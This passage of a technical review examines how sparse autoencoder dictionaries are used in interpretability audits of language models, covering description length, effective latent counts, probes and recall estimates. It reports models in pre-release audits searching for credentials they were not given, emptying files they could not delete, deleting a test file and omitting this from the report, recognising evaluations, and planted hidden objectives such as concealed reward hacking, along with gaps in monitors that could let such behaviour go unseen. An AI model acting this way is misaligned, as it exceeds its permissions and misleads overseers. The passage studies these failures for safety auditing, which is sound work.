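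Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary also strongly disfavors latents for rare concepts. With 40 billion tokens, each latent takes about 72,000 bits to store. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, a new latent saves about 31 bits each time it reduces the number of active latents by one, so it shortens the total description only if its concept occurs at least 2,300 times, or about once in 17 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would occur only about 40 times. Even if its latent replaced the whole 990-bit description each time, it would save less than 40,000 bits. The shortest description therefore has no latent for this concept, whether or not the model represents it.

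Ramírez and Sapiro's results show how flat the minimum can be. They built dictionaries for a single photograph with three search methods. One started with 250 directions and removed the least-used ones, and the other two started with none and added directions one at a time.

| Search method | Directions kept | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Removing directions | 170 | 5.13 |
| Adding directions | 34 | 5.19 |
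| Adding directions, with less training after each | 20 | 5.22 |

The largest dictionary had more than eight times as many directions as the smallest but reduced the number of bits by less than 2%. Any "best" size an auditor reported would therefore mostly reflect the search method.

Other penalties on dictionary size also work against rare concepts. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, penalise each direction's highest score anywhere in the data. A direction active on one input can incur the same penalty as one active on a thousand, which makes its penalty per use a thousand times as large. Zhao and colleagues regard directions that are only occasionally or weakly active as probable noise. This may be reasonable for the small image patches in their experiments, but an auditor may be looking for such a direction.

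Results based on description length have been more consistent about which units to count than about how many units there are. *Structuring Sparsity* uses description length to compare blocks of directions with single directions in DINOv3, an image model. The description covers which blocks are active, the values within them, the remaining error and the dictionary. To decide how much error to allow, the researchers degraded the activations until performance on practical tasks suffered. Classifying and segmenting images required about 80% of the variance, while estimating depth required about 90%. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width, although the best block size fell slightly as the dictionary widened.

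*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) reports a similar result for driving models. Four-dimensional blocks gave the shortest description of any size tested, at four error levels from 20% down to 1%. They also gave the shortest description in all 216 comparisons that varied assumptions such as storage requirements and the number of tokens. Blocks take fewer bits to identify than single directions. Picking out 64 of 1,024 blocks takes about 340 bits, while picking out the same 256 directions individually from 4,096 takes about 1,380. However, these dictionaries all had 1,024 blocks, so the result supports a particular block size but doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

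### Effective counts from entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that depends on how evenly an SAE uses its latents. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the activity, meaning its total score over a sample divided by the total for all latents. The effective count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

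If an SAE uses four latents equally, the effective count is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, along with related formulas that treat rare species differently. One of these, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, gives 1.9 for the unequal shares, so the choice of formula also affects the count.

The effective count gives rare latents less weight, which is a serious drawback for an audit, though Bereska and colleagues consider it an advantage. If a dictionary has 1,000 equally used latents and an experimenter adds a million more that together account for 0.1% of the activity, the effective count rises only to 1,015. In one MLP of Pythia 70M, about 21,000 latents were active in the sample, but Bereska and colleagues calculate an effective count of 5,600. Elsewhere they give 10,000 for the same MLP.

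The effective counts for Pythia levelled off after about 20,000 text samples, so the measure is stable as data grows. But the samples had at most 512 characters each, or very roughly 2.5 million tokens in total, so the count can settle long before the samples include the rare concepts an auditor is looking for.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 known features into five neurons. They calculated each network's features per neuron directly from its weights. They also trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations and calculated the same quantity from the effective count. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure can rank such networks, but it doesn't show that the count itself is correct.

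Small networks that reverse or sort short sequences provide stronger evidence for the count itself. Bereska and colleagues found effective counts of 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, both in networks compiled from explicit programs and in networks trained from scratch. When they compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than the effective count, performance deteriorated and eventually collapsed. They suggest that absolute counts may be meaningful in such constrained settings, but generally recommend using the measure for comparisons.

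Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary width on a network with 64 hidden neurons trained on three simple logical tasks, using SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the effective count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range, which they attribute to splitting, and with a coefficient of 10, the SAE suppressed the features completely. The plateau therefore depends on the penalty, and they acknowledge that changing the SAE's configuration shifts all the counts. The coefficients differ by factors of ten, so the test can't show whether the plateau survives modest changes to the penalty, as it should if the count reflects a fixed set of features.

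The effective count also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the effective count by the number of alive latents in a sample. It compares five kinds of SAE with 65,536 latents each, trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B and the same billion tokens. The ratio was 32.5% for an SAE that reads the average activation of a passage and predicts the average for a neighbouring passage, more than five times the ratio for an SAE that reconstructs individual tokens. If all latents were alive, the effective counts for the same layer would be about 21,000 and less than 4,300. The first SAE learns information that neighbouring passages share, so the two counts partly measure different things, and neither is the number of concepts in the layer.

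When comparing two models, an auditor can avoid some of these problems by using identical SAE settings for both. Bereska and colleagues did this to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed inputs. The effective count rose to as much as twice its original level on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. But identical settings don't guarantee equally good SAEs. If one network's activations are harder to reconstruct at a given width and penalty, that may explain part of the difference in counts.

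### Why the best compression may mix concepts

A short description would be more useful to an auditor if the dictionary that compresses best also separated concepts best. Mencattini and colleagues show that it may not. They add a third quantity to the rate (the average number of active latents) and the distortion (the squared error). This quantity, polysemanticity, measures how far latents mix concepts. For latents with directions $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_m$ and concepts with directions $v_\ell$, it is

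$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat v_i,v_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. The first theorem is that a stricter limit on $P$ can never improve the best achievable combination of rate and distortion, which must be true because adding a requirement can't make the best option better. The more informative results show when mixing helps.

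Suppose a dictionary has only two latents for three concepts, "fever", "cough" and "travel". Fever and cough each occur on 10% of inputs and occur together on 6%, while travel occurs on 20%. The concepts' directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With separate latents for cough and travel, the SAE misses fever, so its average squared error is 0.10. With one latent for "fever and cough" and one for travel, it is wrong only when fever or cough occurs alone, which happens on 8% of inputs, so its error is 0.08. In general, the mixed latent gives a lower error than the latent for cough whenever cough occurs with fever more often than without it.

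An auditor who chose the dictionary with the lower error would therefore get a latent for "fever and cough", even though the model represents the two separately. In the same way, an auditor could miss a dangerous concept that usually occurs alongside a common one, because a single latent combines them. The fever and cough example depends on a shortage of latents, but the coloured shapes show that combined latents can also give the shorter code in a larger dictionary.

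Even if mixing is forbidden, leaving out a very rare concept barely changes the rate or the distortion, just as it barely changes explained variance. In this model, a concept adds its frequency to the rate if it has its own latent and to the distortion if it doesn't, so the two always add up to the average number of concepts per input.

The exact results require perpendicular concepts that are either on or off. Mencattini and colleagues also found the same kind of trade-off when they trained SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be perpendicular. Researchers can't calculate $P$ for language models because they don't know the concepts' true directions, so they use substitute measures of interpretability.

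Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these measures on published SAEs for Gemma. They reasoned that mixing should decrease as the limits on rate and distortion loosen, so they compared pairs of SAEs in which one had tighter limits than the other. For TopK SAEs, the automated interpretability score, which relies on a language model's descriptions of latents, moved in the wrong direction in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The best measure, which tests how well a few latents can classify text, did so in 35%.

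The test isn't decisive, because a sound measure could fail it. The theorem applies to the least mixed SAE possible within each limit, but the published SAEs were not trained to minimise mixing. Still, an auditor who selects a dictionary for its compression has no validated way to check that its latents represent concepts separately.

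## How published audits use learned latents

Auditors of real models have mostly used latents to find hypotheses to test. When a latent activates, the auditor forms a hypothesis from its description and tests it in some other way. In the two research exercises and three pre-release audits below, no conclusion depends on how many latents a dictionary has, and nobody estimates what share of the model's concepts the auditors examined.

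### Behaviours that researchers planted

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the designers of the training didn't intend. They then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective looked for it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. That is a presence claim about one objective in one model, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors would find others.

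The exercise is also weak evidence about latents in particular. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that had no access to the data. Because the teams differed in data access as well as tools, the comparison can't isolate what the tools contributed.

Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made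 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

The SAE tool ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 most active latents at each token. Another language model then discarded latents about syntax, along with every token whose remaining latents had no common theme. The agent received the remaining latents with a description of each. This process could easily miss a relevant latent. A behaviour that appears only in unusual situations may not affect the 50 prompts, and the theme filter would remove a single revealing latent that was active among unrelated ones. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned latents for anything the planting added.

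The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. For a model trained on documents about its scepticism of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would arise in less than 1% of comparisons, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. Two of the prompting tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

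Finding a relevant latent wasn't always enough for the agent to identify the planted behaviour. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the underlying problem. The SAE tool found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to that behaviour, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that recognising evidence for a known hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis. An auditor with a list of a million described latents has the same difficulty.

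These success rates come closer to measuring coverage than any other result in the audits, because the researchers knew what they had planted. But the rates measure the share of runs that found one of 14 planted behaviours, and the models had other quirks that nobody had listed. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

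### Latents that changed during training

Developers often publish a system card describing how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then compared an early version with the final one on several sets of prompts and ranked latents by how much their average activity changed.

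On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the latents whose activity increased the most were related to fake or fictional content. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets of scenarios and in the top five on the others. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial. On one set, Anthropic measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase there.

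Anthropic then tested whether these representations affected behaviour. It selected ten latents related to fiction, fakery or tests, plus four directions calculated by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as "a real scenario" from "a fictional scenario". It suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn while the model responded to 100 of the scenarios. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of them. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to a few per cent, and to 8% to 9% at most, while suppressing ten random latents at the same strength left it at zero.

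This supports a presence claim because the latents were active in the right situations and had an effect on behaviour that random latents lacked. The effect varied between sets of scenarios, and on one set misconduct stayed at zero throughout. In an earlier version of the model, the activity of the four main latents only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might mix awareness of testing with something closer to ethics, though it thinks this is less likely given what activates the latents.

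A count of latents would also have served this audit poorly. An auditor would probably call "this is a test" one concept, but Anthropic investigated it with ten latents, including ones labelled "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". None of the ten is simply a latent for evaluation, and the audit did not need to establish how many concepts they represent.

Anthropic was more cautious about what it didn't find. The analysis of changes found no latents related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight" and says they don't rule out strategic deception. The ranking method would also miss any latent that was equally active before and after training, whatever it represented. Averaging over tokens hides rare activity too. A latent active at strength 10 on one token in 10,000 averages 0.001, so even if it was never active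 before training, it would rank below a latent that rose by 0.01 on every token.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar comparison of several training checkpoints. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on tests of honesty, and latents for science-fiction AI fell on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Staff inspected the latents with the largest changes and saw no "particularly concerning patterns", a finding that covers only the latents they inspected.

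Both audits compare versions of a model, but neither claims that one version has more concepts than another. Each uses a single SAE to measure how strongly the same latents respond in each version. This avoids comparing dictionaries of different quality, provided the SAE works equally well on each version. Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable between versions of both models.

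### Monitoring for concepts chosen in advance

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also selected latents for concepts it had specified beforehand, including deception, distress and awareness of evaluation. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts, and Anthropic used the pairs to identify latents that responded to it. It then monitored these latents on a fraction of the post-training transcripts. One group of latents for evaluation awareness was active for genuine reasons on about 0.1% of reinforcement-learning transcripts, and a latent for panic and anxiety on about 0.5%. These figures estimate how often particular latents respond during training and don't measure how much of the model anyone has examined.

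An active latent can suggest the wrong reason for a model's answer. In one investigation, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic suspected that the model intended to deceive. Anthropic then used an attribution graph, a map of how learned units influence one another and the output, to trace which internal representations had caused the answer. The model had already worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that result influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. Deception latents became active after the model gave its answer, and Anthropic concluded that the model recognised the discrepancy only then. The latents therefore supported the presence claim that the model represented deception, but not the claim that it gave the answer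 in order to deceive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring on a larger scale. Anthropic added concepts such as reward hacking to the list, along with latents that staff noticed while investigating individual transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Other Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. Staff reviewed the most concerning groups.

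In one flagged case, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files showing how its work would be scored. In another, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model emptied files it had been unable to delete. Reviewing the highest activations is a reasonable way to find such cases, but the number of flags would not measure how common they are. Each latent flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, however well the model behaves. Fifty latents that were active independently would together flag about 40% of those transcripts.

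Anthropic also used gradients to find latents that strongly affected the model's output, and steering to test what those latents do. Steering did not always have the effect that a latent's label suggested. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for credentials it had not been given, and a latent for unsafe or risky code was active. Weakening the latent made the model complete its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the action as dangerous. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

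An auditor who only strengthened this latent might have concluded that it protects against misconduct, while one who only weakened it might have concluded the opposite. Anthropic also found no clear correlation between how much latents changed over post-training and how much they affected these actions. This weakens the case for ranking latents by change, as in the two earlier audits, to find those that most affect behaviour.

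### When a concept has no latent

The clearest acknowledgment that a set of latents can be incomplete comes from a case where two methods gave different results. Mythos Preview was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken and left the deletion out of its report. Anthropic read the model's activations with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, the descriptions mentioned a grader that might assess the work. The SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader.

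Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE may have been too small to learn the relevant latent. It is still unclear whether the model was thinking about a grader, because verbalizers can invent details and Anthropic did not test whether the supposed awareness affected the model's actions. But if the auditors had used only the SAE, they would have seen no sign that the model might have been thinking about a grader.

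Anthropic has also come to rely less on latents for some purposes. The Sonnet 4.5 audit suppressed evaluation awareness with ten latents and four directions derived from contrasting prompts. The corresponding experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview used only directions from contrasting prompts. An auditor has to know what to look for to find these directions, but doesn't need an SAE to have learned a suitable latent.

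### What the audits disclose about their dictionaries

Readers could better judge the absence claims in an auditor's report if it stated the width of the dictionary, the share of dead latents, the reconstruction error and the training data. The four audits that used SAEs and describe them in any detail give very little of this information.

| Audit | Where the SAE came from | Width and dead share | Reconstruction error | Training text |
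|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AuditBench* | Layer 50 of the original Llama 3.3 70B | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Middle layer, during post-training | Not given | Stable between versions, no value | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About two thirds of the way through the layers, during post-training | Not given | Stable between versions, no value | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About two thirds of the way through the layers, during post-training | Not given | Not given | Not given |

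The highest latent identification number in the published Sonnet 4.5 examples is 1,016,802, so the dictionary had more than a million latents if Anthropic numbered them consecutively. The total could be higher, and we can't tell from these numbers how many latents were alive. If the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet also held here, a dictionary with a million alive latents would probably miss concepts that occur much less than once in a million tokens of its training text. Nobody outside Anthropic can make that estimate properly without the missing figures.

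The omissions matter little for presence claims. If suppressing a latent changes behaviour and suppressing random latents doesn't, the result holds whatever the dictionary's width. The omissions matter much more for absence claims, because finding no deception latents is stronger evidence if the SAE explains 95% of the variance and was trained on many transcripts of AI agents at work than if it explains 65% and was trained mostly on web pages.

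Readers could also mistake some of the published percentages for the share of a model's concepts that an audit covered. For example, Anthropic reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. That figure is a share of transcripts, and none of the audits reports a share of the model's concepts or attempts a claim about all of them.

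### What governance rules ask for

Pressure for stronger claims comes partly from governance. Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and guidelines introduced between 2019 and early 2026 increasingly call for evidence of properties such as having no hidden objectives, while the accepted tests mostly measure behaviour. Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test record as a model that never had one. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has a capability, but they can't verify that it has no hidden objective.

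They compared the access that the rules presuppose with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. The two differed for at least one kind of claim in each of the seven main cases, which include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They judged the gap especially serious for SB 53, which kept claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill, SB 1047, but dropped that bill's requirement for third-party safety determinations.

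Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the rules is open to dispute. They distinguish what a law accepts from what an outsider could verify, and a company may be able to comply by documenting its own procedures. They also acknowledge that deciding what access evaluators should have is partly a normative judgement. Their claim that governance "demands" proof of absence is therefore stronger as a criticism of what people may infer from compliance than as a description of legal duties.

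An outside evaluator's experience gives the argument some support. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release and found that the model often said it was being evaluated. Anthropic reports that Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. *AuditBench* gives evidence against the argument, since prompting tools found more planted behaviours than any tool that read the model's internals. But the models in that study still displayed their behaviours in suitable conversations, even though they rarely confessed to them, whereas the argument concerns a model that would suppress the behaviour too.

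The same reasoning applies to latents, since a hidden objective that the SAE fails to reconstruct would not appear in the auditor's list. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability can't yet close the gap by itself. They want developers to extend voluntary pre-release access to cover three kinds of internal evidence, none of which is a count of latents: comparisons of the model before and after training, activation patching (replacing part of a model's activity to see what changes), and linear probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a given property from activations).

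Unlike a list of latents, a probe has error rates that an auditor can measure on labelled examples. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic tests, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would still produce about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. The measured rates also apply only to the kinds of deception in the labelled examples, so when a probe flags nothing, that is weak evidence that other kinds are absent.

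## How to test a coverage claim

To report what share of a model's concepts an audit covered, an auditor must first build a list of concepts to measure against. The other kinds of claim need different evidence, and the dictionary's size matters little for most of them.

### Presence claims

For a presence claim, an auditor can use the two tests that Templeton and colleagues proposed, which check whether a latent is specific to the concept and whether it affects the model's behaviour. One of their latents for Claude 3 Sonnet shows how much work this can take. It was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it might have been detecting Python errors, spelling mistakes or faulty code in general. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set it to a high value on a correct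 program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted what the program would have printed without the bug.

The prose examples were useful because they could have proved the description wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank evidence for a latent's description roughly as follows. A description has weak support if it rests on a few activating texts, and stronger support if it predicts the latent's activity on unseen texts. The best support comes from testing it on texts that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it, and from showing that it doesn't fit similar latents equally well.

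Interventions can mislead too. If an auditor replaces an activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that loss may be what changes its behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this problem:

$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

Here $z$ contains the original scores and $z'$ the edited ones, so the reconstruction error stays in place and only the intended change reaches the model.

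Steering can also succeed with a latent that doesn't detect the concept. In the toy network that Bal studied, some latents were never active when their matching feature was present. Removing such a latent's contribution changed nothing, yet steering with it changed the right output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when activity is copied from one input to another along a direction that combines two unrelated parts. One part varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying along this direction changes the answer by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. An auditor should therefore remove the latent's contribution on ordinary inputs as well as steer with it. Even then, removing a latent that the model uses may have no visible effect if another part of the model performs the same function.

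Even a well-supported presence claim doesn't show how a model will behave. Templeton and colleagues point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and that finding a latent for deception shouldn't by itself change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is.

### Absence claims and supervised probes

A concept can lack its own latent because it is too rare for the dictionary or because other latents represent it instead. Auditors can test for absence more directly by training a supervised probe on labelled examples to detect the concept in the activations.

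Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues had released for it. For each task, they trained a classifier on up to 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with probes trained on the full activation. When they picked the method with the best validation score for each task, they picked the SAE classifier on 14 of the 113, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. It also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. The number of latents in the dictionary made relatively little difference, so a very wide dictionary can't replace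 a probe, though SAEs with more latents active at once did better.

In one of their examples, a latent for living rooms identified English texts that mentioned them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. An auditor working with French text could have wrongly concluded that the model had no such concept.

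Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a concept closer to what auditors look for, whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and then tested the classifiers on new collections with different jailbreaks. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new requests. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

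Samuel Marks, who led the exercise with a planted reward-hacking objective, disputes what such comparisons show about SAEs. He expects that classifiers built from a few latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. This is a fair objection to treating the results as a measure of completeness, but it applies less to another result from Smith and colleagues. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, and these did significantly worse on new requests than probes on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The absence claim fails whichever side is right, because the probe shows that the activations contain the information.

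The same thing happens outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network trained on particle-physics data. It reports that a linear probe predicted errors in estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed validation for that task. Better agreement between training runs doesn't seem to help much either. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a sparse-coding method whose results vary less from seed to seed, but it performed about as well as the strongest SAEs on the same 113 language tasks when only the best one or five latents were used.

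Probes also have failings. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, as Smith and colleagues found when their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. It can also detect information the model never uses. Finally, a probe can fail on cases unlike its training examples. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that when features share dimensions, a concept may look linear across the combinations a probe was trained on but not across new ones. A probe trained on lies in conversation might therefore miss deception in a coding task.

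| | Probe works on new kinds of examples | Probe does no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A latent passes the presence tests | The concept is present | The probe's examples or labels are probably at fault |
| No latent found | The information is present and the dictionary missed it | No sign of the concept at this layer, in examples like these |

Only the bottom-right result supports a claim that the concept is absent, and the auditor has to state which layer and examples the test used. The result is stronger evidence if the same procedure detects the concept in a model where researchers have planted it.

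### A percentage needs a list

To measure coverage, an auditor can draw up a reference list of concepts, look for each one in the dictionary and report the share found, known as recall. Suppose the auditor draws 60 topics at random from a catalogue of computer-security topics and finds latents for 48 of them. The recall is 80%, but another 60 topics would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. For a found share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, its limits are

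$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0.8$ and $n=60$, the limits are 68% and 88%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 70% to 90% here, which is close enough. But if the auditor had found all 60, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would run from 94% to 100%.

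| Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| 480 of 600 | 80% | 77% to 83% |
| 60 of 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% |

The interval accounts only for sampling error in drawing the 60 topics from the auditor's catalogue. It does not extend to medicine, ways of deceiving a user, or concepts that have no name. Templeton and colleagues, by contrast, looked for every London borough, so their figure of about 60% has no sampling error for boroughs. It has no valid interval as an estimate for all the places Claude knows, because they did not draw the boroughs at random from a list of places.

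The mix of common and rare concepts on the list strongly affects recall, since common concepts are much more likely to have latents. Suppose 30 of the 60 topics are common and 30 are rare, and the auditor finds all the common ones but only 18 of the rare ones. Recall is still 80% overall, but only 60% for the rare topics, with an interval of 42% to 75%. If 90% of the catalogue is rare, estimated recall for the whole catalogue falls to 64%. An auditor should therefore report common and rare concepts separately, or weight each group by its share of the catalogue.

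A concept should count as missing from the dictionary only if the model has it. Templeton and colleagues checked this by asking Claude to list the boroughs, which it could do. A probe can check for concepts that a model can't or won't discuss. The auditor also has to choose the list of concepts before examining the dictionary. *Position* argues that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, and latents can suggest topics that nobody thought to list. But those topics can't count towards recall, because the dictionary is certain to contain them.

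Recall also depends on what counts as finding a concept. Bal listed 83 concepts from unrelated subjects and compared their directions with the latents of a published GPT-2 dictionary. Only 7 concepts (8%) matched a latent, and one of those latents had no causal effect in the tests. This result doesn't show that the GPT-2 dictionary is much less complete than Claude's, because Bal compared directions, while Templeton and colleagues judged written explanations.

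*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses a rule that can match one concept to several latents. The rule starts with the latent whose activity best matches the labelled examples, sets aside the examples it accounts for, and adds the latent that best matches the rest. It repeats this until adding another latent no longer improves the match. To correct for accidental matches, the researchers subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same search.

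For recall, a correction for accidental matches is more suitable than subtraction. Suppose the search also finds 12 of the 60 topics in an untrained SAE, so a concept with no real latent has a 20% chance of an accidental match. If $s$ is the true share of concepts with latents, the expected recall is $s+0.2(1-s)$. Setting this equal to the observed recall of 0.8 gives $s=0.75$, so the estimated share is 75% instead of 80%.

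The same work on concept annotations also tests the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. If the matched latents represent stripes, at least one should become active when stripes are added, and all should become inactive when the stripes are removed. In SAEs for two image models, wider dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. An auditor who measured only the matches would have reported that coverage kept improving with width.

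Researchers can measure recall against a complete list of concepts only in synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves, as Korznikov and colleagues did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their synthetic benchmark as a minimum test because every feature in it is a direction by design, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing the test doesn't show what share of a real model's concepts an SAE finds, because the total number of those concepts is still unknown.

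### Bounding what nobody has seen

No list includes everything, so auditors also want to know how common an unseen concept could be. Suppose something is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent. The probability of not seeing it in $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor sees no instance in $n$ tokens, the frequency is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, seeing none in 10 million tokens puts the frequency below about 3 in 10 million. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about 3 billion tokens.

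The bound assumes that the auditor's detector would catch every instance. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The bound also covers only how often something occurs in text like the sample, not whether the model represents it. A model could contain a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase that never occurs in 3 billion ordinary tokens.

By the same rule, if an auditor's procedure finds all 20 concepts that researchers planted, its miss rate for similar concepts is below about 14%. If researchers plant only 10 and it finds them all, the upper limit is about 26%.

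The Good-Turing estimate addresses unseen concepts collectively. If a sample contains $n$ occurrences of concepts, and $f_1$ of the concepts occur exactly once, the share of all occurrences that belongs to unseen concepts is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

A concept seen only once was nearly missed, so many such concepts suggest that others were missed altogether. Suppose people label 10,000 occurrences of concepts in a model's transcripts, and 300 of the concepts appear only once. Then about 3% of further occurrences (300 / 10,000) should be of concepts not yet on the auditor's list.

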